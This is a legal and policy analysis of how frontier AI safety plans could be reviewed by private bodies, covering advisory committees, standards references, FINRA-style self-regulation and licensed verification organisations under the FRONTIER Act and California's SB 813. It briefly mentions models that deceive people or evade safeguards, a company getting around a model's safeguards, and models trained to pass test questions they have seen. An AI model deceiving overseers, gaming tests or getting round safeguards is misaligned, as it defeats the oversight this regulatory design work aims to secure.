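The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has many advisory committees, each for a type of drug or other product, and usually decides for itself whether to consult one. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the application to a committee or explain why it did not. The committee's vote does not bind the agency. In November 2020, ten of the eleven members who voted on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab rejected its one favourable trial as primary evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021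 based on its effect on plaques in the brain, and three committee members resigned.

With the reactor model, a regulator under political pressure could not keep a difficult safety plan from the experts. The model would also add a step to every approval, but the small number of frontier developers makes that more manageable than for drugs. The FDA's approach saves the experts' time for difficult cases but relies on the regulator to recognise them. Under either model, the committee members are advisers rather than officers, so the Appointments Clause does not restrict who may choose them.

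### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Advisory committees have to follow a different set of rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to obtain advice. Its main requirements are:

- **A charter.** The committee must file a statement of its purpose, duties and expected cost before it meets.
- **Balance.** Its membership must fairly represent different points of view, and the agency must guard against undue influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members.
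- **Openness.** The agency must announce meetings in advance, normally hold them in public, keep minutes and make the committee's papers available.
- **Supervision.** A federal official must approve the agenda, attend each meeting and be able to adjourn it.
- **Expiry.** The committee ends after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets a different period.

The openness rules would be hard to apply to safety plans, which may contain trade secrets, evidence about weapons, or details of how a company protects its model weights. The Act allows closed sessions for such material if the agency head gives written reasons. A committee on frontier AI might hold much of its discussion in private and publish a redacted report.

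The Act also limits advisory committees to giving advice, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. The President or a federal officer must make the decision. This supports the conclusion that a regulator whose statute does not address the question cannot let its expert committee give interim approvals, even though the committee is public.

A committee with power to decide could fall outside the Act. Congress expressly exempted the Preventive Services Task Force, and the Supreme Court treated that exemption as confirmation that the Task Force was no longer advisory. A statute that creates an approving committee should include its own rules on balance, minutes and public access, because the Act's rules may not apply.

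### Directors of a private delegate as officers

Some critics of the horse-racing statute would apply the Appointments Clause to private delegates too. The Cato Institute argues that the Authority's directors are officers because they hold continuing positions and issue binding federal rules. No one with the constitutional power to appoint officers chose them. In Cato's view, a court should ask whether someone holds significant government power, not whether they work for a public or private organisation. Otherwise the government could avoid constitutional limits by giving its powers to a private corporation.

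The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in 2026, as it had in 2024, reasoning that under *Lebron* the Authority is not a government entity subject to the Appointments Clause. The Reason Foundation's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* summarizes a brief urging the Supreme Court to take up the question. The summary says that the Eighth Circuit essentially adopted the Fifth Circuit's analysis in its since-vacated 2024 judgment, and that the Sixth Circuit had not considered the point.

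A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, would give the Appointments Clause an even larger role. It argues that courts should judge a private delegation by the ordinary intelligible principle test, which the racing statute passes, but strike down the Authority's powers because nobody appointed its members properly. The FTC's supervision would then matter much less, since even a closely supervised inferior officer needs a valid appointment.

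Cato is right that calling a body private should not let the government avoid the Constitution, but *Lebron* already covers corporations that the government creates and controls. The private nondelegation doctrine covers those that it empowers but does not control. Cato's approach could also apply widely. If power alone made someone an officer, many of the Federal Aviation Administration's private designees, who issue certificates with legal effect, might need appointments from a department head. The requirement that an officer hold a continuing position established by law may limit how many people are covered. The directors of a single body that Congress put in charge of safety plans would meet that requirement more easily than the staff of one of several licensed assessors, hired by a developer for a particular review.

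The two doctrines can be difficult to satisfy together. To keep a private delegate subordinate, Congress might let the regulator appoint the delegate's board and approve its budget, as the FCC does for the company that runs the telephone subsidy fund. But the more Congress is involved in creating and controlling the body, the more likely a court is to treat it as governmental and its directors as officers of the United States. The scheme would be easier to defend under both doctrines if a department head appointed the directors, could dismiss them at will and could review their decisions.

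## Standards bodies and industry self-regulators

The directors of a private delegate attract so much constitutional scrutiny because they decide what other companies may do. A standards body usually has no such power, because the technical standards it publishes bind nobody until a law gives them some effect. Its power over AI developers would depend on the job the law gives it.

### Three jobs for a standards body

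A standards body could write a standard that the regulator adopts into its own rules. For example, the regulator could require every safety plan to use the body's published method for testing a model's hacking ability. A developer that ignored the method would then be breaking the regulator's rule, because the regulator chose to adopt the standard.

A standard can also create a presumption of compliance. The law keeps its general requirement, such as that a plan must be adequate, and tells officials to presume that a plan is adequate if it meets the standard. A developer may use another method but must then show that it is good enough. If the regulator may still reject a plan that meets the standard when new tests reveal a danger, the standard mainly saves time. Otherwise, the standards body in effect decides what the law requires of every developer that follows the standard.

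Writing a standard is separate from deciding whether a particular plan meets it, and only that decision amounts to approval. Many standards bodies don't make such decisions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes standards and leaves certification to others. A body that only writes standards can't give an interim approval, so the choice between versions A, B, C and D doesn't apply to it. But depending on how a rule cites its standards, the body can still gain the power to change the law without an official's decision.

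### Fixed and floating references

American agencies usually adopt outside standards through incorporation by reference. The rule names a document instead of reprinting it, and the document's text then has the same force as the rest of the rule. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where that is practical and lawful. Under another statute, the text counts as properly published only if the people affected can reasonably obtain it and the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, approves the incorporation. Federal Register regulations limit each approval to one edition, excluding later revisions.

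It matters which edition of a standard a rule refers to. For example, a 2027 rule might require safety plans to provide for cyber tests that meet a certain private standard. The 2027 edition of that standard requires human experts to spend at least 100 hours attacking the model. In 2028, the standards body publishes a revision that cuts this to 20 hours, on the theory that automated tools now do most of the testing.

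If the rule cites the 2027 edition, developers must still provide 100 hours until the regulator amends the rule, normally after public notice and comment. If the rule cites the standard "as revised from time to time", the requirement falls to 20 hours when the new edition takes effect, although no official has decided that 20 hours is enough. A revision to 500 hours would likewise increase developers' legal duty without a government decision.

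The fixed reference is easy to defend because the regulator has read and adopted a finished text, much as the coal commission did with the producers' proposals in *Adkins*. The floating reference is harder to defend because, as in version C, a private decision takes effect before an official acts. It is worse than version C in one respect, since the new edition doesn't lapse if the regulator never reviews it. If the statute doesn't mention floating references, an opponent can also argue that this one is an unauthorised subdelegation.

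But fixed references go out of date, and in frontier AI this would happen quickly. Congress found a compromise for toys in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which turned a private toy standard, ASTM F963, into a federal rule. When the standards body ASTM International revises the standard, the revision becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the Commission determines within the first 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. This is version D applied to a standard instead of a plan. An AI regulator with the same power could have blocked the cut to 20 hours if its staff had read the revision.

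### Harmonised standards in Europe

The European Union relies mainly on the presumption. Its product laws set out general requirements, such as that a toy must not endanger a child, and leave the technical detail to "harmonised standards". The process runs in this order:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to the European standards bodies, stating which legal requirements the standard should cover.
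2. A committee of experts drafts it. For AI, this is a joint committee of CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Both are private associations of national standards organisations.
3. The national members comment on the draft during a stage called the enquiry, and usually vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
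5. From then on, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The European Commission thus controls what the experts work on and whether the result has any legal effect. For the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission promises in its *General FAQ* a substantive review of each standard before the reference is published. The reference names a particular edition, so a revised standard needs a new reference. In the cyber testing example, a developer that followed only the 2028 edition would have no presumption of conformity until the Commission had published a reference to that edition.

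Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how this official step affects a private text. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre. The builder blamed pyrite in the crushed stone that Irish Asphalt had supplied, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to read the European standard for such stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private association had written it, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal. The Court stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting. It also held that the presumption didn't settle the builder's contract claim, so a supplier can meet a harmonised standard and still lose a lawsuit over defective goods.

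If these standards are law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies finance themselves partly by selling copies. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission denied the request because it wanted to protect the publishers' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since citizens must be able to check what the law requires of a product. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards. In the United States, the D.C. Circuit reached a similar practical result in 2023, when it held that fair use allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards incorporated into law online for non-commercial purposes.

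An AI regulator that cites a private standard should therefore expect to have to publish that standard. This is a problem for safety plans, because a detailed test for biological or cyber risk may be dangerous to publish, and developers can train a model to pass questions they have seen. The regulator could publish the method and passing score while keeping the test questions secret.

### The AI Act standards in 2026

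The European process is careful but slow, and the AI standards are well behind the law they are meant to support. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted a shortcut, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry goes well, the members may skip the formal vote. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version, which it starts as soon as the first is published. Some first editions may therefore appear with known criticisms unanswered, which makes the Commission's review more important and an early second edition likely.

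The standard furthest along is EN 18286, which covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. A later Digital Policy Alert entry gives 14 October 2026 as the date of entry into force. Adoption alone does not create the presumption of conformity, and in June CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still listed it as not harmonised.

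A risk management standard would be closer in subject to a safety plan, but CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for enquiry in May. Neither document is really meant for frontier developers. The Estonian standards organisation EVS ties EN 18286 to Article 17 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can for now rely on a code of practice to show they meet them.

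There is also some dispute about who writes these standards. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant met the Commission in January 2025 to ask about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the joint AI committee. Public reviewers can correct errors in a finished text, but it is harder to make up for the absence of people who took no part in drafting it.

### How the SEC supervises FINRA

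A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its own industry, investigates members and punishes them, under a public agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the American model. Stockbrokers have regulated themselves in some form since a group of New York traders signed an agreement in 1792. In the 1930s Congress kept that system but put it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

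FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, and a firm that wants to deal in securities with the public generally has to join it. The Sixth Circuit's *Eric Smith v. SEC* (2026) notes that the government neither funds FINRA nor chooses its leaders. The SEC's control is over what FINRA does:

- **Rules.** FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which can also amend FINRA's rules itself. Most changes need SEC approval, but a change counts as approved if the SEC misses its deadline. Some, such as changes to fees, take effect on filing, and the SEC then has sixty days to suspend them.
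- **Discipline.** A three-member FINRA panel hears a case, and FINRA's own appeal council reviews it. The member can then appeal to the SEC, which may uphold, change or cancel the penalty, and after that to a federal appeals court.
- **Enforcement in court.** If a member ignores a penalty, FINRA can't sue to enforce it. Only the SEC can.

The horse-racing statute lacks the last safeguard, since the Authority may sue on its own. But FINRA's discipline has the same gap in time that troubled Duncan in the racing case, because a penalty can take effect before the SEC rules on an appeal. An appeal within FINRA usually suspends the penalty, but an appeal to the SEC does so only if the SEC orders a suspension.

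SEC review of a self-regulator's decision can take years. *Frank Black v. SEC* (W.D.N.C. 2026) describes the case of a broker whom FINRA fined and barred for life, partly for alleged false testimony and fabricated documents. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and was out of the business until December 2023, when the SEC cancelled the bar about five weeks after he sued. The SEC did so because FINRA had handed over some of its records too late, a mistake the SEC did not consider harmless. FINRA later dropped the part of the case that the SEC had sent back. The statute gave the SEC full power to reverse FINRA, but the lack of a deadline mattered more in Black's case.

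### Alpine and the timing of an expulsion

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (D.C. Circuit, November 2024) is the closest a court has come to ruling on the timing problem in version C. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Salt Lake City brokerage, of misusing customers' assets and charging unreasonable fees. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the violations. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that FINRA then concluded the firm had broken the order more than 35,000 times and opened a fast-track case to expel it.

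Under FINRA's rules, an expulsion in the fast-track case would have taken effect at once. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but a brokerage barred from trading loses its customers and staff within weeks, and winning the appeal would not bring them back. The D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body may not expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. It ordered a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the full case, that stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the deadline for requesting review had passed.

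The ruling is narrow. The court let the fast-track hearing go ahead because it did not think taking part would irreparably harm Alpine. It did not hold that every FINRA penalty must wait for SEC review, and it left the trial court to decide the broader claim that FINRA is unconstitutional.

That claim failed on 23 April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole suit. She found that FINRA is private, so its officers need no constitutional appointment, and that it is subordinate to the SEC. The firms' demand for a jury trial must go directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine intends to appeal. In another broker's case, now before the D.C. Circuit, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Kielczewski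 v. SEC* (2026) argues that FINRA's hearing officers need a constitutional appointment because they enforce federal law. In the Sixth Circuit case, the broker withdrew his delegation challenge after FINRA described itself as a subordinate aid to the SEC, so the court has not ruled on it.

FINRA meanwhile changed its rules, through an amendment filed with the SEC, so that an expulsion takes effect only after the SEC finishes its review or the time for requesting one expires (FINRA, 2025). The amendment covers ordinary disciplinary cases as well as fast-track ones, which is more than the court required. In a companion filing, FINRA addressed other sanctions that had been taking effect immediately.

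For safety plans, *Alpine* bears most directly on a delegate that withdraws an approval or refuses to renew one. A developer with a model in use would be in Alpine's position, and the safest rule would keep the old approval in force until the regulator had reviewed the delegate's decision. The drawback, as the securities cases show, is that a firm accused of tens of thousands of violations may go on serving customers while the SEC reviews its expulsion. If the delegate has withdrawn approval because a model helps people make weapons, the public can't wait for the review, so the regulator needs its own power to suspend deployment the same day.

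An interim approval is the reverse case because it helps the developer, while any irreversible harm falls on the public. *Alpine* therefore matters to version C mainly when the developer publishes the weights, which cannot be undone.

### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States create a body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. Hassabis is the chief executive of Google DeepMind, which the body would regulate. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power.

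The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were public. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would check for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the method was shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis proposes updating the tests perhaps every quarter and letting the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

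Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted his proposed AI standards body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who welcomed the idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release from the first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presents the disagreement as being about whether the government alone should have the final say.

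While the scheme is voluntary, the body's verdict has no legal force. Hassabis's essay does not state whether a federal agency must confirm that verdict once passing becomes compulsory. If an agency must confirm it, the scheme is version B. If the private verdict alone is enough to let a model onto the market, the scheme is version C without the expiry date, and the Fifth Circuit would very probably reject it.

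The quarterly updates raise the floating-reference problem again. A new benchmark could bring a company under the law, and a new test could keep its model off the market. The SEC has 45 days under the securities statute to act on an ordinary rule change but can take up to 240 days on a contested one. Hassabis's body would have updated its tests twice more by then. An overseeing agency could set the subjects and passing levels by rule and let the body replace individual test questions at any time.

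The body would also judge models, whereas a safety plan covers the developer's whole system for managing risk. A model can pass and later become more dangerous because somebody has connected it to better tools. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, their response for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say they think the science of testing is too immature to certify a model at a single moment. They would have the body certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead, which is much closer to approving a safety plan.

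Nguyen and colleagues accept the FINRA template as a reasonable starting point, and report that the White House was already reviewing a similar proposal within days of Hassabis's essay. Their main objection is that developers would fund the body that tests their models. They compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to address this conflict by giving public members a majority on its board, but they worry that such members can come to favour other interests over time.

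One proposal would split the work among three groups. People paid entirely with non-industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, perhaps the research organisation RAND together with a civil liberties group. Developers would have to commit to funding and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

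This division largely separates writing a standard from deciding who meets it. It improves on Hassabis's plan, which gives both jobs to the same body. The source of neutral funding is less clear. If Congress provided the money, the standards would depend on annual budgets. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the body would have pre-release access to every leading model and would produce findings that are themselves national security secrets. No FINRA examination has produced such findings, so FINRA's practice of publishing disciplinary decisions would be a poor guide.

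### What carries over to an industry of a few firms

FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and this changes how several of its features would work.

The SEC's powers over FINRA transfer best to AI because they don't depend on the number of members. An AI statute could let a public agency rewrite a self-regulator's rules, review its decisions from scratch and keep all court enforcement. It could also adopt FINRA's rule that an expulsion takes effect only after review. Compulsory membership would transfer too, and would be cheap to administer.

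Industry funding is harder to copy. When 3,000 firms share the cost, a firm that dislikes a decision can't do much damage by threatening to stop paying, but six developers sharing it equally would each provide about 17% of the budget, and the staff would know whose fees pay their salaries. A fixed statutory levy that the agency collects would reduce this pressure.

Treating members impartially would also be harder. A FINRA rule about sales commissions affects thousands of competitors in much the same way, but a threshold for frontier models might cover one company's next release and not another's, and everyone on the board would know which. Nearly every decision would involve the conflict in *Carter Coal*, where large producers set terms for their smaller rivals. Developers' employees could advise on tests but should have no vote on thresholds or individual plans.

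Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would also face an antitrust problem, because competitors that agree to hold back their products normally risk a lawsuit. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court exempted the exchange's fixed commission rates from antitrust law because Congress had put them under the SEC's active supervision. An AI body would need comparable supervision or, better, an express exemption.

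Expulsion would be a much weaker threat in frontier AI than in brokerage. When FINRA expels a brokerage, customers will find another. A body that expelled one of six frontier developers would remove a large part of the market, perhaps including a government supplier, so it would hesitate to do so. It would probably rely more on smaller penalties and conditions on particular models.

The SEC would be the hardest part to reproduce. It had decades of experience and a large expert staff before FINRA took its present form, and courts call FINRA subordinate because the SEC can actually check its work. Congress could give a new AI agency the same powers in a single statute, but for its first few years the agency would supervise people who knew far more about frontier models than its staff did.

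## Licensed private assessors in American AI bills and statutes

American legislators working on frontier AI have mostly preferred several licensed private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to a single self-regulator like FINRA. Each developer would hire one IVO. California wrote the term into law in September 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. Neither the California law nor the federal bill lets an IVO approve a safety plan.

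### From regulatory markets to bills

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

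Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in 2025, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have required companies to take part. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to participate. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

The nonprofit Fathom turned the theory into legislation, sponsoring California's SB 813. In its statement welcoming the federal bill, Fathom (2026) described itself as the developer of the verification model, which it promotes to policymakers across the country. Similar proposals have appeared in Ohio and Connecticut. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes the trade group TechNet's complaint about Ohio's IVO proposal and Connecticut's pilot programme,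 each built on different assumptions.

### Who would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that they split up the draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill.

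The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents to the government.
- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
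- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period. It must also retain an IVO.

A company must meet both financial thresholds to reach a tier. A company that had raised and spent $15 billion but earned only $1 billion would need an auditor but no IVO, however dangerous its model was. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them.

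Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor checks compliance each year and needs no government licence. The IVO, a private firm that the government licenses, judges whether the company's plan, internal governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models the company uses only in-house. ARI's blueprint reserves that judgement for the government.

The standard an IVO applies is only partly technical. Safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how large and how likely each is. An assessor can measure how well a model helps with a cyberattack, but it cannot test how much medical progress would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of that attack. The Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for plans and assessments, which could narrow the question. Unless those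 requirements are very detailed, the IVO will still be making a judgement about public policy.

### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that sets out the tests and metrics it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrective action, which subcontractors it would hire, and what qualifications its staff have. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks may advise on the decision. The bill thus has a public official approve the assessor's safety-related plan in advance, rather than the developer's.

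The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its plan was misleading, that it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, that it lost its independence or broke its statutory duties, or that new technology made its methods obsolete. The final ground for revocation is that models the IVO verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless the IVO reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

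This exception gives an IVO a good reason to put problems in writing. It may also encourage the IVO to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make serious warnings harder to spot. The bill sets no fixed term for a licence, so an IVO would not have to prove its competence again unless the Under Secretary required it by rule.

A very large developer must retain an IVO within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, or within 90 days of reaching the top tier, whichever is later. If no suitable firm applies, the duty never begins. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

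### From a report to an emergency order

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over a draft that the government has never seen, at least not under the procedure in the bill. If a developer received a report on 1 March, this would follow:

1. By 15 March, 14 days after receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
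2. Within seven days of that answer, so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By 31 March, 30 days after the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its plan, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report by then.

If new evidence leads an IVO to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, a faster round of review begins. The IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to evaluate the response. The Under Secretary must receive the response and the evaluation within 21 days of the developer's receiving the report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or to check whether a company has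 carried out a recommendation.

None of these dates depends on when a developer releases a model. A developer could release one the day after a favourable report, and the next scheduled report might be six months away. The IVO would have to report sooner if it decided the new model had undermined its earlier finding, but by then the public could already be using the model.

If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Only the Secretary may issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement, and can act without a referral from an IVO.

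The first order is provisional and is based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip both if the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Anyone who violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

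This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause addresses events like the suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the government used an export control directive to suspend access after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The clause covers only restrictions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might still avoid it by giving a different reason for a similar directive.

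### Whether a developer may ignore its IVO

Suppose an IVO finds a developer's cyber tests too weak and recommends another month of testing before the next release. The developer answers on day 14 that it intends to do nothing, and the IVO calls this inadequate. If the developer then sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes the redacted report by day 30, it has probably broken no rule in the text of the bill.

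Section 5 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for a very large developer that fails to retain an IVO, give it access, respond to its reports, obtain an extra assessment or publish required information. The same penalties apply if the developer makes a material misrepresentation in its post-assessment report. Section 5 does not penalize a developer for declining a recommendation or require it to accept one.

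The only corrective action duty that Section 5 creates is to describe what the developer has done or will do. A prosecutor could argue that developers have further duties, because one sentence in the section extends "corrective action obligations under this section" to models used in-house. A prosecutor could also cite a provision elsewhere in the bill that requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase more naturally concerns failings of the IVO, since it appears among the rules for IVOs and only an IVO has a licence to lose. Even if the Under Secretary read it as a power over developers, the list of penalties does not mention breaches of such a rule.

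The developer's own plan provides a better basis for enforcement. Section 4 requires the company to implement and comply with its published plan or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the company promised rigorous cyber tests in its plan, the Attorney General could use the IVO's report to help prove that it broke the promise. If it promised to follow every IVO recommendation, refusing one would itself be a violation. The Under Secretary could try to make such a promise a minimum requirement for plans, but developers would argue that Congress deliberately left it out.

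A developer risks more by falsely promising to run the extra tests than by openly refusing. Telling the Under Secretary that it will run them, with no intention of doing so, is a misrepresentation that the bill punishes. A developer that refuses faces only bad publicity and perhaps trouble in a later lawsuit, unless the danger is grave enough for an emergency order.

Fathom recognises this weakness in a bill it otherwise praises. It mainly asks for the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

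### The bill on the scale from A to D

The FRONTIER Act gives the assessor less power than any of the four versions. Even in version A, the assessor's advice informs a decision on deployment, but the IVO advises an official who makes no such decision, because the bill does not require approval. The Under Secretary's silence also has no effect, so the bill has nothing like version D's deemed approval. Sexton objects that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide, before a model is released to the public, whether to block it.

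That gap makes the scheme easy to defend under the private nondelegation doctrine. An IVO cannot fine a developer, sue it or keep its model off the market. It can refer violations to the federal and participating state attorneys general, but they decide whether to sue. The IVO's right to see unredacted records and question staff is the closest the bill comes to the private searches that Duncan condemned in the horse-racing case. But the developer chooses the IVO, and only a public prosecutor can seek a penalty if the developer refuses access. Both the Fifth and Sixth Circuits would probably uphold the arrangement.

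Congress could change this with a short amendment. If it allowed developers to release a model only with a favourable IVO opinion, the IVO would gain the power of version C without the expiry date. If it instead let the Under Secretary order corrective action based on an IVO's report, a public official would make the binding decision, which would give Fathom much of what it wants at little constitutional risk.

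### How SB 813 lost its legal force

California's SB 813 originally offered a reward like Ball's, but amendments over a year and a half removed it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the enacted text and summaries of the earlier drafts. Under the first draft about AI, from March 2025, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would certify AI models and applications, and could withdraw certificates. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could use the certificate as an affirmative defence, which is a ground for defeating the claim.

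In May 2025, a weaker rule replaced the defence. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could try to prove otherwise. A careless developer with a certificate could now lose a lawsuit. But people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so the value of the presumption would have depended on how much evidence a court required to overcome it.

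The draft of January 2026 dropped the presumption. It renamed the private bodies IVOs and had a new state commission designate them, but the IVOs could still certify and decertify models. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, two groups that are rarely on the same side. TechNet complained that the scheme now lacked clear incentives. The complaint was fair, because a certificate no longer gave a developer any protection.

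By the summer, the bill centred on the commission. Its seven members would have included an AI safety researcher, two business representatives and the Attorney General or a deputy. They would have written two levels of standards, one for systems that met the requirements of state law and one for systems that went well beyond them. The Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that no seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for everything from medicine to transport. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure. Amendments in August removed the commission.

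Governor Gavin Newsom signed the pared-down bill on 9 September 2026. The Assembly had passed it by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors apply to become IVOs, what criteria they must meet, and how it will suspend or remove them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A designated IVO reports every year on its methods, funding and any changes to its application.

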